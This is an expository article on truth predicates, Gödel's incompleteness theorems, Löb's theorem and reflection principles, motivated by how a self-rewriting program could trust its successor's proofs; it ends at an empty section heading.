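# Truth predicates, reflection principles and self-trust in formal systems for self-improving agents

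## What does it mean for a formal system to talk about proof and truth?

In mathematical logic, a truth predicate is a formula meant to hold of exactly the true sentences of some language, and a reflection principle is an axiom saying that whatever a given theory proves is true. Both matter for programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose a program acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it is about to hand over to a faster program that uses the same axioms and rules. It cannot check the successor's proofs beforehand, since finding them is the successor's job, so it must first prove that any theorem the successor proves is true. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes the same demand for a machine about to change its own source code, and notes that the machine cannot affirm even that its current reasoning is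 sound. Explaining why requires first showing how a system of axioms can contain statements about its own proofs, and how far it can contain statements about truth.

### Theories and code numbers

A formal theory T is a set of axioms and rules of inference such that a computer can tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ.

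The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has the symbol 0, a stroke ′ for the successor (the next number), signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. *Axiomatic Truth Theories and Reflection Principles* (De Coster, 2021) lists its axioms in seven lines. Zero is not the successor of any number, and numbers with the same successor are equal. Two axioms define addition (x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′) and two define multiplication (x × 0 = 0 and x × y′ = (x × y) + x). The last line is the induction schema: for every formula φ(x), if φ holds of 0, and if φ holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of all numbers. The schema gives infinitely many axioms, one per formula, but a program can recognise each of them by its form. What follows holds for PA and for every stronger theory with mechanically checkable axioms. It also holds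 for ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, because arithmetic translates into the language of sets.

Sentences of PA are about numbers and nothing else. Kurt Gödel made them bear on sentences and proofs by giving every expression a number, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through a scheme close to Gödel's own. Each symbol gets a number: 1 for "0", 2 for the stroke, 5 for the equals sign, and so on. A string of symbols then becomes a product of prime powers, with 2 raised to the number of the first symbol, 3 to the number of the second, 5 to that of the third. The sentence "0 = 0" has symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is

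2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

A machine can also recover an expression from its code, because every number has only one factorisation into primes. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², so it encodes the symbols numbered 1 and 2, which form the expression 0′, PA's name for the number one. A proof is a list of formulas and gets a code by the same method. The details of the scheme do not matter as long as a machine can both encode and decode. The code of φ is written ⌜φ⌝.

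Operations on sentences, such as putting "not" in front of one, now correspond to computable functions from codes to codes, and PA has a formula that represents each such function. The most useful formula of this kind is Prf(x, y), which holds when x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y. Since proof-checking is mechanical, for any two specific numbers T proves either that the first codes a proof of the sentence coded by the second or that it does not.

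### The provability predicate

The provability predicate □ adds an existential quantifier to Prf, so □φ abbreviates ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝), or "there is a number that codes a proof of φ". Logicians call sentences of this form Σ₁ (Sigma-1). They assert that some number has a property that a finite computation can check. Checking whether a given number codes a proof of φ always finishes, but searching through all the numbers for one may not. The search will confirm □φ if a proof exists and run forever if none does.

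Three facts about □ carry nearly all of the later arguments:

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has some definite code n, and T can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of φ. D2 records that anyone holding a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ can join them into a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 over again, this time with its argument carried out inside T. As Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, explains, the three now go by the name of the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions. (Some texts number the last two the other way round.)

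D1 applies only to sentences that T proves. It does not imply that T proves φ → □φ, and for many sentences φ, T does not. Nothing in the list lets us infer φ from □φ either.

### The diagonal lemma and the liar

Self-reference enters through a lemma that takes a few lines to prove. For every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

*The Diagonalization Lemma*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructs the sentence D as follows. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of the code of the result of putting the numeral for x in place of the variable in the formula with code x". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). D then means that A holds of the code of the result of putting the numeral for k in place of the variable in the formula with code k. That formula is B(x), so the result is B(k), which is D. This calculation can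 be carried out in T, so T proves that D is equivalent to the statement that A holds of D's code.

The lemma guarantees that T proves that D is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝). It does not establish that the two sentences have the same meaning, so interpreting D as the statement that D itself has the property A goes beyond what the lemma provides. The theorems below need only the equivalence.

Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth follows at once. Suppose that the language of T had a formula Tr(x) that behaved as a truth predicate should, so that T ⊢ Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Then:

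1. Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬Tr(x). This gives a sentence L, the liar, with T ⊢ L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝).
2. L is a sentence of the language like any other, so T ⊢ Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.
3. From these two, T ⊢ L ↔ ¬L, which is a contradiction.

A consistent theory therefore has no such formula. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, proved this in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Their proof assumes only that T is consistent and contains a modest fragment of PA. T does not need checkable axioms, so they take T to be the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. It follows that no arithmetical formula picks out the codes of the true sentences.

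PA cannot define a truth predicate for its whole language, but for any fixed level of quantifier complexity, it can define one for sentences up to that level. The predicate itself is at that level or above, and the liar sentence built from it is not among the sentences it covers.

Gödel found this result before his incompleteness theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, he was trying to prove the consistency of analysis in 1930, needed a notion of arithmetical truth, and ran into the liar paradox. A form of incompleteness follows immediately. Arithmetic can define the set of provable sentences, using □, but not the set of true ones, so the two sets differ. If everything provable is true, then some true sentence is unprovable. This argument does not produce an example, though, and Gödel wanted one that would satisfy colleagues in Vienna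 who distrusted any talk of truth.

The liar paradox has an analogue for programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate that examines a proposed replacement for a program and always halts with "accept" or "reject". The paper constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0, which counts as no improvement. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, a real improvement. Either verdict is therefore wrong, so a gate that always answers and never accepts a bad replacement must reject some good ones. A program that acts only on proof does this by design. How much it must reject matters, as does whether that includes a copy of itself.

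### Gödel's sentence

Now put provability where truth stood. The diagonal lemma applied to ¬□ gives a sentence G with

T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

If T proved G, then by D1 it would prove □G, and by the equivalence it would also prove ¬□G. So a consistent T does not prove G. Since G is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove G, G is true but unprovable in T, which is surprising but not contradictory.

The liar sentence L and the Gödel sentence G are constructed in the same way, but only L makes T inconsistent, because T can prove less about provability than it was supposed to prove about truth. For truth, T was supposed to prove both Tr(⌜L⌝) → L and its converse. For provability, T has D1 but does not prove □φ → φ in general. Suppose T did prove □G → G. Since G implies ¬□G, T would then prove □G → ¬□G, hence ¬□G, hence G. But D1 would then give □G, making T inconsistent. So T is consistent only if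 it does not prove □G → G. Löb's theorem generalizes this result to every sentence φ. If T does not prove φ, it does not prove □φ → φ either.

The same sentence yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Write ⊥ for some plain absurdity, such as 0 = 0′, and let Con(T) be the sentence ¬□⊥, which states in code that T is consistent. The idea is to make T itself run through the argument that G is unprovable:

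1. T ⊢ □G → ¬G, from the equivalence that defines G.
2. T ⊢ □□G → □¬G, by D1 and D2 applied to line 1.
3. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
4. T ⊢ □G → □¬G, from lines 2 and 3.
5. T ⊢ □G → □⊥, because proofs of G and of ¬G combine into a proof of ⊥.
6. T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G, and therefore T ⊢ Con(T) → G.

If T proved Con(T), it would also prove G, which no consistent T does. So a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. Fairly little arithmetic is enough. The version that Saitou and Noguchi checked requires T to extend the part of PA that allows induction only for Σ₁ formulas.

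The proof uses all three derivability conditions, and with a different formula for provability the theorem can fail. J. Barkley Rosser devised a predicate that holds of φ when some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. In a consistent theory, this predicate is true of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet T proves that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. Some number n codes a proof of ¬⊥ in T, and T proves that no number up to n codes a proof of ⊥. Any larger number that coded a proof of ⊥ would fail Rosser's condition, because n is smaller and codes a proof of ¬⊥. This argument does not show that T is consistent. The second theorem applies to formulas that express provability in the ordinary way, and the derivability conditions are the usual test for that.

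This point matters in practice when a machine writes such proofs. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, had the language model Claude write a formal proof for the proof assistant Agda. The first specification of the function that lists theorems required it to include every theorem but did not require it to exclude everything else. As a result, Claude found a very short proof of a sentence that looked just like the second incompleteness theorem but was unrelated to it. The correct development took about 50,000 lines.

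### Consistent and wrong

Even if a program could certify its successor's consistency, that guarantee would be too weak for its needs. A theory T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Σ₁-soundness is between the two and requires that T prove no false Σ₁ sentence. This means that whenever T proves that some number passes a certain finite check, some number does pass it.

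PA has all of these properties. The second theorem does not prevent people from proving PA consistent by other means. Gerhard Gentzen did so in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA, and the Lean library of Saitou and Noguchi contains a proof that PA is Σ₁-sound.

Let U be the theory obtained by adding to PA the axiom ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent". U is consistent, because otherwise PA could refute the new axiom and so prove Con(PA), which the second theorem rules out. But U is not sound, because the new axiom is false. U is not even Σ₁-sound, since the axiom is a Σ₁ sentence ("some number codes a proof of 0 = 0′ in PA"). Every proof in PA is also a proof in U, so U proves that U is inconsistent. With □ now standing for provability in U, this means that U proves □⊥ but not ⊥, so the converse of D1 does not hold in general. It does hold for a Σ₁-sound theory, because if the theory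 proves □φ, then □φ is true, and so φ has a proof in the theory.

If a consistent extension of PA proves that every number passes some finite check, then every number does pass it. PA proves every true Σ₁ sentence, since it can verify an example by calculation, so if some number failed the check, the extension could prove that too and would contradict itself. Consistency is therefore enough to make a theory reliable when it proves claims such as "this program never enters a forbidden state", but not when it proves claims such as "this program eventually reaches its goal". A successor that reasoned in a consistent but unsound theory could prove that some search will end when it never will, and could act on the proof.

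The program in the opening puzzle sought full soundness, but the language of T cannot express it. Stating "everything that T proves is true" requires a truth predicate for the language of T, and by Tarski's theorem that language has none. The nearest substitute inside the language is an infinite list of sentences, one sentence □φ → φ for each φ.

### Standard and nonstandard numbers

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. By Gödel's earlier completeness theorem (1929), every consistent theory has a model. The standard model of PA is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a sentence of arithmetic is true, without qualification, when it holds in that model. U is consistent, but one of its axioms is false of the ordinary numbers, so it must have a nonstandard model.

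In any model of U, some element c satisfies the formula for "c codes a proof of 0 = 0′ in PA". This c cannot be an ordinary number, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof, and whatever PA proves holds in every model of U. De Coster explains that every model of PA begins with a copy of the ordinary numbers, and that a nonstandard model has further elements after all of them. The element c is one of these further elements, so although it satisfies PA's formula for coding a proof, it does not decode into a finite list of formulas. U therefore proves of each ordinary number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 0′, and also proves that such a code exists. Gödel called this defect ω-inconsistency.

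Stronger axioms do not remove these nonstandard models. Any consistent theory that contains PA and has checkable axioms cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G, so it has a model in which G is false and a nonstandard element counts as a proof of G. For example, in set theory, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) point out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean can construct a model of ZFC together with the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent".

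These models also show how the step from □φ to φ can fail. In a model of U, □⊥ (with □ again for provability in PA) is true because of c, but ⊥ is false, so the implication □⊥ → ⊥ is false. The model satisfies all the axioms of PA, and PA proves only what holds in all its models. PA therefore does not prove that if it proves 0 = 0′, then 0 = 0′.

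## Why can a consistent system not certify its own proofs?

PA does not prove □⊥ → ⊥. This formula is the weakest of several, called reflection principles, that express the idea "what T proves is true." A consistent theory proves none of these principles about itself.

### Four reflection principles

- Consistency, Con(T), is ¬□⊥. In logic "not A" amounts to "if A, then ⊥", so this is the same as □⊥ → ⊥.
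- Local reflection is the list of all sentences □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection is the list of all sentences ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), one for each formula φ(x) with a number variable. Here □φ(x) means that T proves the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for x in place of the variable.
- Global reflection is the single sentence ∀x (Prov(x) → Tr(x)), where Prov(x) means that x codes a theorem of T. In words, every theorem of T is true.

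Global reflection states directly that T is sound, but the language of T has no truth predicate to express this. Adding a new symbol Tr is not enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) points out, the principle would be vacuous without axioms for Tr, because Tr could then hold of every sentence and therefore of every theorem.

Suppose the axioms for Tr include Tr(⌜φ(x)⌝) ↔ φ(x) for every formula φ(x) of arithmetic. Global reflection then implies uniform reflection, because □φ(x) gives Tr(⌜φ(x)⌝), which gives φ(x). Uniform reflection implies local reflection, because a sentence is a formula with no free variables. Local reflection implies consistency, because its instance for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥.

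Conversely, consistency does not imply local reflection. Let T be sound, and take the instance of local reflection □□⊥ → □⊥, where φ is □⊥. Con(T) is ¬□⊥, so together with this instance it implies ¬□□⊥. This means that T does not refute Con(T) or, equivalently, that T + Con(T) is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the instance either.

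Local reflection also does not imply uniform reflection. A proof from local reflection uses only finitely many instances □φ → φ. If T proves φ, then T proves the instance. Otherwise, the instance follows from the true sentence ¬□φ. Everything in the proof therefore follows in T from a true sentence π, the conjunction of these sentences ¬□φ. Uniform reflection for PA's Σ₁ truth predicate is a single sentence that covers all Σ₁ sentences, and ¬π is equivalent to one of them. If T + π proved this single sentence, it would prove □¬π → ¬π and hence ¬□¬π, which states the consistency of T + π. This would contradict the second incompleteness theorem.

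### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a counterpart to Gödel's sentence, a sentence H that T proves equivalent to its own provability: T ⊢ H ↔ □H. Gödel's sentence has to be true and unprovable if T is consistent. Henkin's could apparently be provable and true, or unprovable and false. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T proves it. An earlier draft dealt with H alone, and a referee suggested the general statement that now bears Löb's name:

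If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

H meets the condition by construction, so T proves H.

For the proof, assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S with T ⊢ S ↔ (□S → φ), so S is equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". Then:

1. T ⊢ S → (□S → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. T ⊢ □(S → (□S → φ)), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □S → □(□S → φ), by D2.
4. T ⊢ □S → (□□S → □φ), by D2 again.
5. T ⊢ □S → □□S, by D3.
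6. T ⊢ □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □S → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. T ⊢ S, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. T ⊢ □S, by D1.
10. T ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents this alongside a proof that Santa Claus exists. Take the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and suppose that it is true. Then if it is true, Santa Claus exists, and we have supposed that it is true, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. So it is true, and Santa Claus exists. This is Curry's paradox. Löb gave a version of it at the end of his paper, with any sentence A in place of "Santa Claus exists", and remarked that it does not use the word "not".

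The informal argument moves from "the sentence is true" to the sentence itself, but T has no corresponding step from □S to S. Lines 1 to 6 avoid needing one by deriving □φ from □S. Only line 7 moves from a sentence's provability to the sentence itself, and the proof needs that step only for φ. A truth predicate would allow the step for every φ, which is why the paradox about truth is a real contradiction. T proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, so no contradiction follows for provability.

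The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. Con(T) is □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥. T also proves ⊥ if it proves any of the stronger reflection principles in full. T does prove some instances of local reflection, since a theory that proves φ also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem it proves no other instances, so T can certify proofs of φ only if it already proves φ.

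T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself:

T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

To prove the displayed sentence, which we call ψ, we assume □ψ and □(□φ → φ) in T. By D3, the second assumption gives □□(□φ → φ), which together with □ψ and D2 gives □□φ. The second assumption and D2 also give □□φ → □φ, so □φ follows. Hence T ⊢ □ψ → ψ, and Löb's theorem yields T ⊢ ψ. When φ is ⊥, this means T proves that if T proves its own consistency, then T is inconsistent.

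No overlooked law of provability could help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a system called GL, which adds D2 and the formalised version of Löb's theorem to propositional logic as axioms, and D1 as a rule. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL yields every law about □ that PA proves and that can be written using only "and", "not", "if" and □. A computer can decide whether a given formula is one of these laws.

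### Accepting proofs one at a time

Löb's theorem does not prevent a theory from accepting a proof that someone lays before it. For each particular number m and each sentence φ,

PA ⊢ Prf(m, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

If m codes a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and therefore also proves the implication "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ". If m does not, PA can check that by calculation and refute the "if" part, which also proves the implication. According to Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Gödel noticed this in 1938, in a lecture not published until 1995. It is now called explicit reflection.

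PA can also certify any finite batch of proofs. For any fixed n, PA proves, by checking n + 1 cases, that if some number up to n codes a proof of φ, then φ. The same method works for a limit on length, because only finitely many proofs are shorter than a given number of symbols. Logicians call this small reflection.

A small change to this principle makes it unprovable in PA, if PA is consistent. Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, studied the effect of putting boxes in front of the claim that m is a proof. With one box the principle becomes □Prf(m, ⌜φ⌝) → φ, that is, if PA proves that m codes a proof of φ, then φ. When m codes no proof of φ, PA can refute Prf(m, ⌜φ⌝), so the principle is equivalent in PA to □⊥ → φ. With ⊥ for φ, this is Con(PA). Each further box gives a strictly stronger principle, and local reflection is stronger than all of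 them.

Why, then, can PA not put the separate cases together? It proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of ⊥, and it even proves that it can do this every time:

PA ⊢ ∀x □(x does not code a proof of ⊥).

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* gives the argument, which can be formalized in PA. Take any x. If x does not code a proof of ⊥, a calculation shows this, and that calculation is a proof. If x does code a proof of ⊥, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including the sentence that x codes no such proof. Without the box, the displayed sentence would be Con(PA), so a proof that every case is provable is weaker than a proof that every case holds. In some nonstandard models of PA, every case is provable but Con(PA) is false, because a nonstandard element codes a proof of ⊥ and calculations about ordinary numbers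 never involve that element.

### Accepting fragments of the theory

PA can certify more than finite batches of proofs. Any single proof uses only finitely many of PA's infinitely many axioms. Let PA_n be the theory with just the first n axioms. Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1952 that PA ⊢ Con(PA_n) for every n. PA also proves uniform reflection for each PA_n, so a single theorem can cover infinitely many proofs, with no limit on their length.

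The argument uses PA's truth predicates for limited levels of quantifier complexity. Given a fragment and a formula φ(x), some level covers both. PA proves the standard proof-theoretic result that any proof of an instance of φ(x) in the fragment can be rewritten so that no line goes above that level. PA can then show that the axioms are true and that each step preserves truth, so by induction along the proof, the last line is true.

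One consequence is that no finite fragment of PA is equivalent to the whole. If one were, PA would prove its own consistency by proving the fragment's. A fragment strong enough for the second incompleteness theorem to apply cannot prove its own consistency, so PA has to use induction axioms from outside the fragment to prove it. The proofs of Con(PA_n) therefore use more of the induction schema as n grows.

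PA proves that each of its fragments is provably consistent. This statement, ∀x □Con(PA_x), is a formal version of Mostowski's theorem. Every proof in PA belongs to some fragment, so if PA could drop the box, it could conclude that no proof in PA ends in ⊥, which is Con(PA). But Artemov notes that recovering even one particular fragment's consistency from this general statement would require a step of the form □φ → φ.

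The separate proofs combine exactly when PA proves, for some single finite fragment W, that W proves every sentence F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, a condition Artemov credits to Elijah Gadsby. PA then proves ∀x F(x), because it has uniform reflection for W. So PA cannot prove, for any single finite fragment, that the fragment proves every sentence of the form "n does not code a proof of ⊥". Artemov proposes that a verified method for producing such proofs should count as a consistency proof in its own right, which changes what it means to prove a general claim.

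### A rule in place of an axiom

Instead of the axiom □φ → φ, one could give T a rule that lets it infer φ once it has proved □φ. Rohit Parikh studied this rule in 1971. It adds no theorems to a Σ₁-sound theory, because such a theory already proves φ whenever it proves □φ, but it can make proofs much shorter. For this reason, *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) calls provability with the rule "fast provability".

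Adding the rule can make a consistent theory inconsistent. For example, the theory U, which is PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, proves □⊥, so one application of the rule would give ⊥.

The rule is weaker than the axiom because it applies only to theorems. Line 7 of Löb's proof passes from □φ to φ while □S is still a supposition. T has proved □S → □φ but not □φ, so the rule does not apply and the argument stops. The axiom would allow the step because it can be used under a supposition.

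This difference matters in ordinary reasoning as well as in Löb's proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* considers theorems of the form A ∨ □A, meaning that A is either true or provable in T. Anyone who trusts T would conclude that A is true. With the axiom, T could prove A too, but the rule doesn't help, because T may not have proved either A or □A. For example, either T is consistent, or it proves everything, including Con(T). This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves Con(T) ∨ □Con(T). If T could always infer A from A ∨ □A, it would therefore prove its own consistency.

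T also cannot prove that its rule is harmless. That would require proving that φ is a theorem whenever □φ is, which means proving □□φ → □φ for every φ. When φ is ⊥, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, an instance of local reflection for the sentence □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T proves this instance only if it proves □⊥, and no Σ₁-sound theory proves □⊥. So a program could search for an ordinary proof of φ each time T proved □φ, and every search would succeed, but T would not prove that every search succeeds.

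### Would such a proof be worth anything?

A common reply is that nothing of value has been lost. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* concludes that even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would give no reason to believe that the theory is consistent.

The reply is right about evidence for a doubter, and Löb's theorem strengthens it. If a theory with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic proved local reflection for itself, using the ordinary provability predicate, it would prove every sentence, so the certificate would show that the theory was inconsistent.

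But the second theorem also rules out certificates that would have been informative. David Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories such as set theory in a much weaker theory that deals only with finite objects. Someone who doubted set theory might have trusted the weaker theory. But set theory proves everything the weaker theory proves, so if the weaker theory proved set theory consistent, set theory would too. The same argument applies to any theory T and any part of it. Any remaining consistency proof for T must use some principle that T lacks, as Gentzen's proof for PA does.

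The reply also assumes that a reflection principle is meant to reassure. Someone who already relies on T mainly uses the principle as a step in reasoning. They may learn that T proves φ without seeing the proof, perhaps because another reasoner found it or because it is too long to write out. To conclude φ, they need □φ → φ as a premise. An unsound theory would supply this premise too, but that is no objection to using it. An inconsistent theory supplies every premise, and nobody concludes from this that proofs in general are worthless. A proof's worth depends on its axioms, which this person has already accepted.

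Several logicians hold that accepting the axioms also commits a person to the premise. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) mentions the view that someone who accepts T may naturally accept reflection over T as well. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses an attempt to make this precise, which sets two conditions on what a person takes on by accepting T and, with the help of small reflection, derives every instance of uniform reflection from them. The conditions are open to dispute, since anyone who rejects the conclusion can reject one of them. But the derivation does identify what T lacks, which is a commitment that comes with using the axioms but does not follow from them. Gödel argued similarly in a 1951 lecture that anyone who perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and so has an insight that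 cannot be derived from the axioms.

Such a person can add the insight to T as a new axiom. The larger theory proves reflection over T, but it does not prove reflection over itself, because Löb's theorem applies to it too.

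## What does adding a truth predicate or a reflection principle make provable?

We can give a theory the reflection principles it lacks either by adding them as axioms or by adding a truth predicate whose axioms imply them. The second method shows more about where the extra theorems come from, because we can add the truth axioms in stages and see at which stage PA's soundness becomes provable.

### Three theories of truth

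Let Tr be a new predicate symbol for the truth of arithmetical sentences. It does not apply to sentences that contain Tr, so the liar paradox does not arise. The theory TB (Tarski biconditionals) adds to PA the sentence Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of arithmetic. It also allows formulas containing Tr in the induction schema.

The theory CT⁻ (compositional truth) has general clauses in place of the biconditionals. Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło (2021), in *The two halves of disjunctive correctness*, state them for all arithmetical sentences A and B. Leaving out one technical clause, they are:

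- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
- A ∧ B is true if and only if both A and B are true, and A ∨ B is true if and only if at least one of them is.
- ∀x A(x) is true if and only if A(n) is true for every number n, and ∃x A(x) is true if and only if A(n) is true for some n.

CT⁻ has induction only for formulas without Tr. CT has the same clauses and also has induction for formulas that contain Tr. Both theories prove every biconditional of TB, and the proof for each φ works up from its parts.

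A theory is conservative over PA if it proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not already prove. TB is conservative, and the argument, which *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* traces to Tarski, is short. A proof in TB uses only finitely many biconditionals, for sentences φ₁, …, φₖ, and arithmetic can define truth for a finite list. Let D(x) be the formula

(x = ⌜φ₁⌝ ∧ φ₁) ∨ … ∨ (x = ⌜φₖ⌝ ∧ φₖ).

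Replacing Tr with D throughout the proof turns the biconditionals into theorems of PA and the induction axioms for Tr into ordinary induction axioms. A conclusion that doesn't contain Tr is unchanged, so PA proves it too.

The same substitution shows that TB is too weak to prove that, for every arithmetical sentence A, either A or ¬A is true. If TB proved this, PA would prove the same claim with D in place of Tr, but that claim is false because D holds of at most k sentences.

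CT is not conservative, because it proves that PA is sound:

1. Every axiom of PA is true. For the six single axioms this follows from the biconditionals. For the induction schema, take any formula A(x), and suppose that A(0) is true and that A(n′) is true whenever A(n) is. Induction on the formula "A(x) is true" shows that A(n) is true for every n, so ∀x A(x) is true. A single induction axiom containing Tr thus takes care of infinitely many axioms of PA.
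2. The axioms of logic are true, and the rules of inference lead from truths to truths. For example, if A → B and A are both true, the clauses imply that B is true.
3. Take any proof in PA. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so by induction on n, every line up to the nth is true. (A line with free variables counts as true if all its numerical instances are.) So the last line is true.

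This is global reflection for PA, the statement that every theorem of PA is true. Since 0 = 0′ is not true, CT also proves Con(PA). CT proves much more than Con(PA). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has the same arithmetical theorems as ACA, a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers. Talk of truth can replace talk of sets because a formula A(x) can stand in for the set of numbers of which it is true.

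### How much induction soundness needs

Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved in 1981 that CT⁻ is conservative over PA. Ali Enayat, Mateusz Łełyk and Bartosz Wcisło later showed that a polynomial-time program can turn any CT⁻ proof of an arithmetical sentence into a PA proof of it. CT⁻ can show that each step of a proof preserves truth, but it lacks the induction needed to extend this to whole proofs.

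Some nonstandard models of CT⁻ count the disjunction 0 ≠ 0 ∨ (0 ≠ 0 ∨ (0 ≠ 0 ∨ …)) as true when it has a nonstandard number of disjuncts. Since 0 ≠ 0 is not true, the clause for "or" implies that the disjunction stays true when its first disjunct is removed. But removing disjuncts one by one never reaches the end in a standard number of steps, so no contradiction appears. Induction on the length of the disjunction would rule this case out.

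CT⁻ remains conservative over PA even with the added axiom that all of PA's induction axioms are true. A theory can therefore prove that PA's axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth without proving that all of PA's theorems are true.

Step 3 of the soundness proof uses more induction for Tr than global reflection requires. Let CT₀ be CT⁻ with induction for formulas that may contain Tr but whose quantifiers are all bounded, as in "for all x up to n". This is too little for step 3, because a line with free variables is true only if all of its infinitely many instances are. Kotlarski nevertheless argued in 1986 that CT₀ and CT⁻ with global reflection prove the same theorems. Richard Heck and Albert Visser later found a gap in his derivation of global reflection, and for a time nobody knew whether the result held. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017)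 showed that a variant of CT₀ is not conservative, and Łełyk then proved the full equivalence.

The principle that a true disjunction, however long, has a true disjunct is also equivalent to global reflection over CT⁻, though it looks much weaker. Cieśliński and colleagues prove this by adapting Yablo's paradox, a relative of the liar. Take a list of sentences φ₀, …, φ_c such that φ₀ is true and each φⱼ₊₁ is true if φⱼ is. Let ψ₀ be φ₀, and let ψⱼ be "φⱼ, or one of the earlier ψ's is false".

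Suppose that every true disjunction has a true disjunct. Take a list of sentences φ₀, φ₁, … in which φ₀ is true and each later φⱼ is true if φⱼ₋₁ is. Let ψⱼ be the sentence "φⱼ, or one of the earlier ψ's is false". Then every ψⱼ is true. If some ψⱼ were not, then φⱼ would not be true, ψⱼ₋₁ would be true, and no ψ before ψⱼ₋₁ would be false. So ψⱼ₋₁ could be true only because φⱼ₋₁ is, but then φⱼ would be true as well. Every φⱼ is also true. If some φⱼ were not, then because ψⱼ is true, the disjunction "one of the earlier ψ's is false" would be true. One of its disjuncts would then be true, so some ψ would not be true, which is a contradiction. This gives induction along any list of sentences, from which Cieśliński and colleagues derive global reflection. The converse principle, that a disjunction with a true disjunct is true, adds no arithmetical theorems.

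Philosophers have argued about what these results mean for deflationism, the view that truth is only a device for expressing generalisations such as "every sentence of the form 'p or not p' is true". Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland objected that if truth is only such a device, its axioms should not prove new facts about numbers. TB proves no new facts about numbers, but it does not prove the generalisations either. CT proves them, but it also proves Con(PA). CT⁻ partly avoids the problem, since it is conservative and proves the example about "p or not p", but it does not prove the generalisation about the long disjunctions.

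De Coster defends another reply, that the strength comes from reflecting on a weak theory of truth and not from truth itself. This reply relies on a theorem of Volker Halbach's. If TB is strengthened slightly, so that its biconditionals cover formulas with a number variable, then adding uniform reflection for the resulting theory gives CT. For each sentence A, the biconditionals prove that ¬A is true if and only if A is not. PA can verify that such a proof exists for every A, and we can then use uniform reflection to conclude that the equivalence holds for every A.

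### Adding reflection repeatedly

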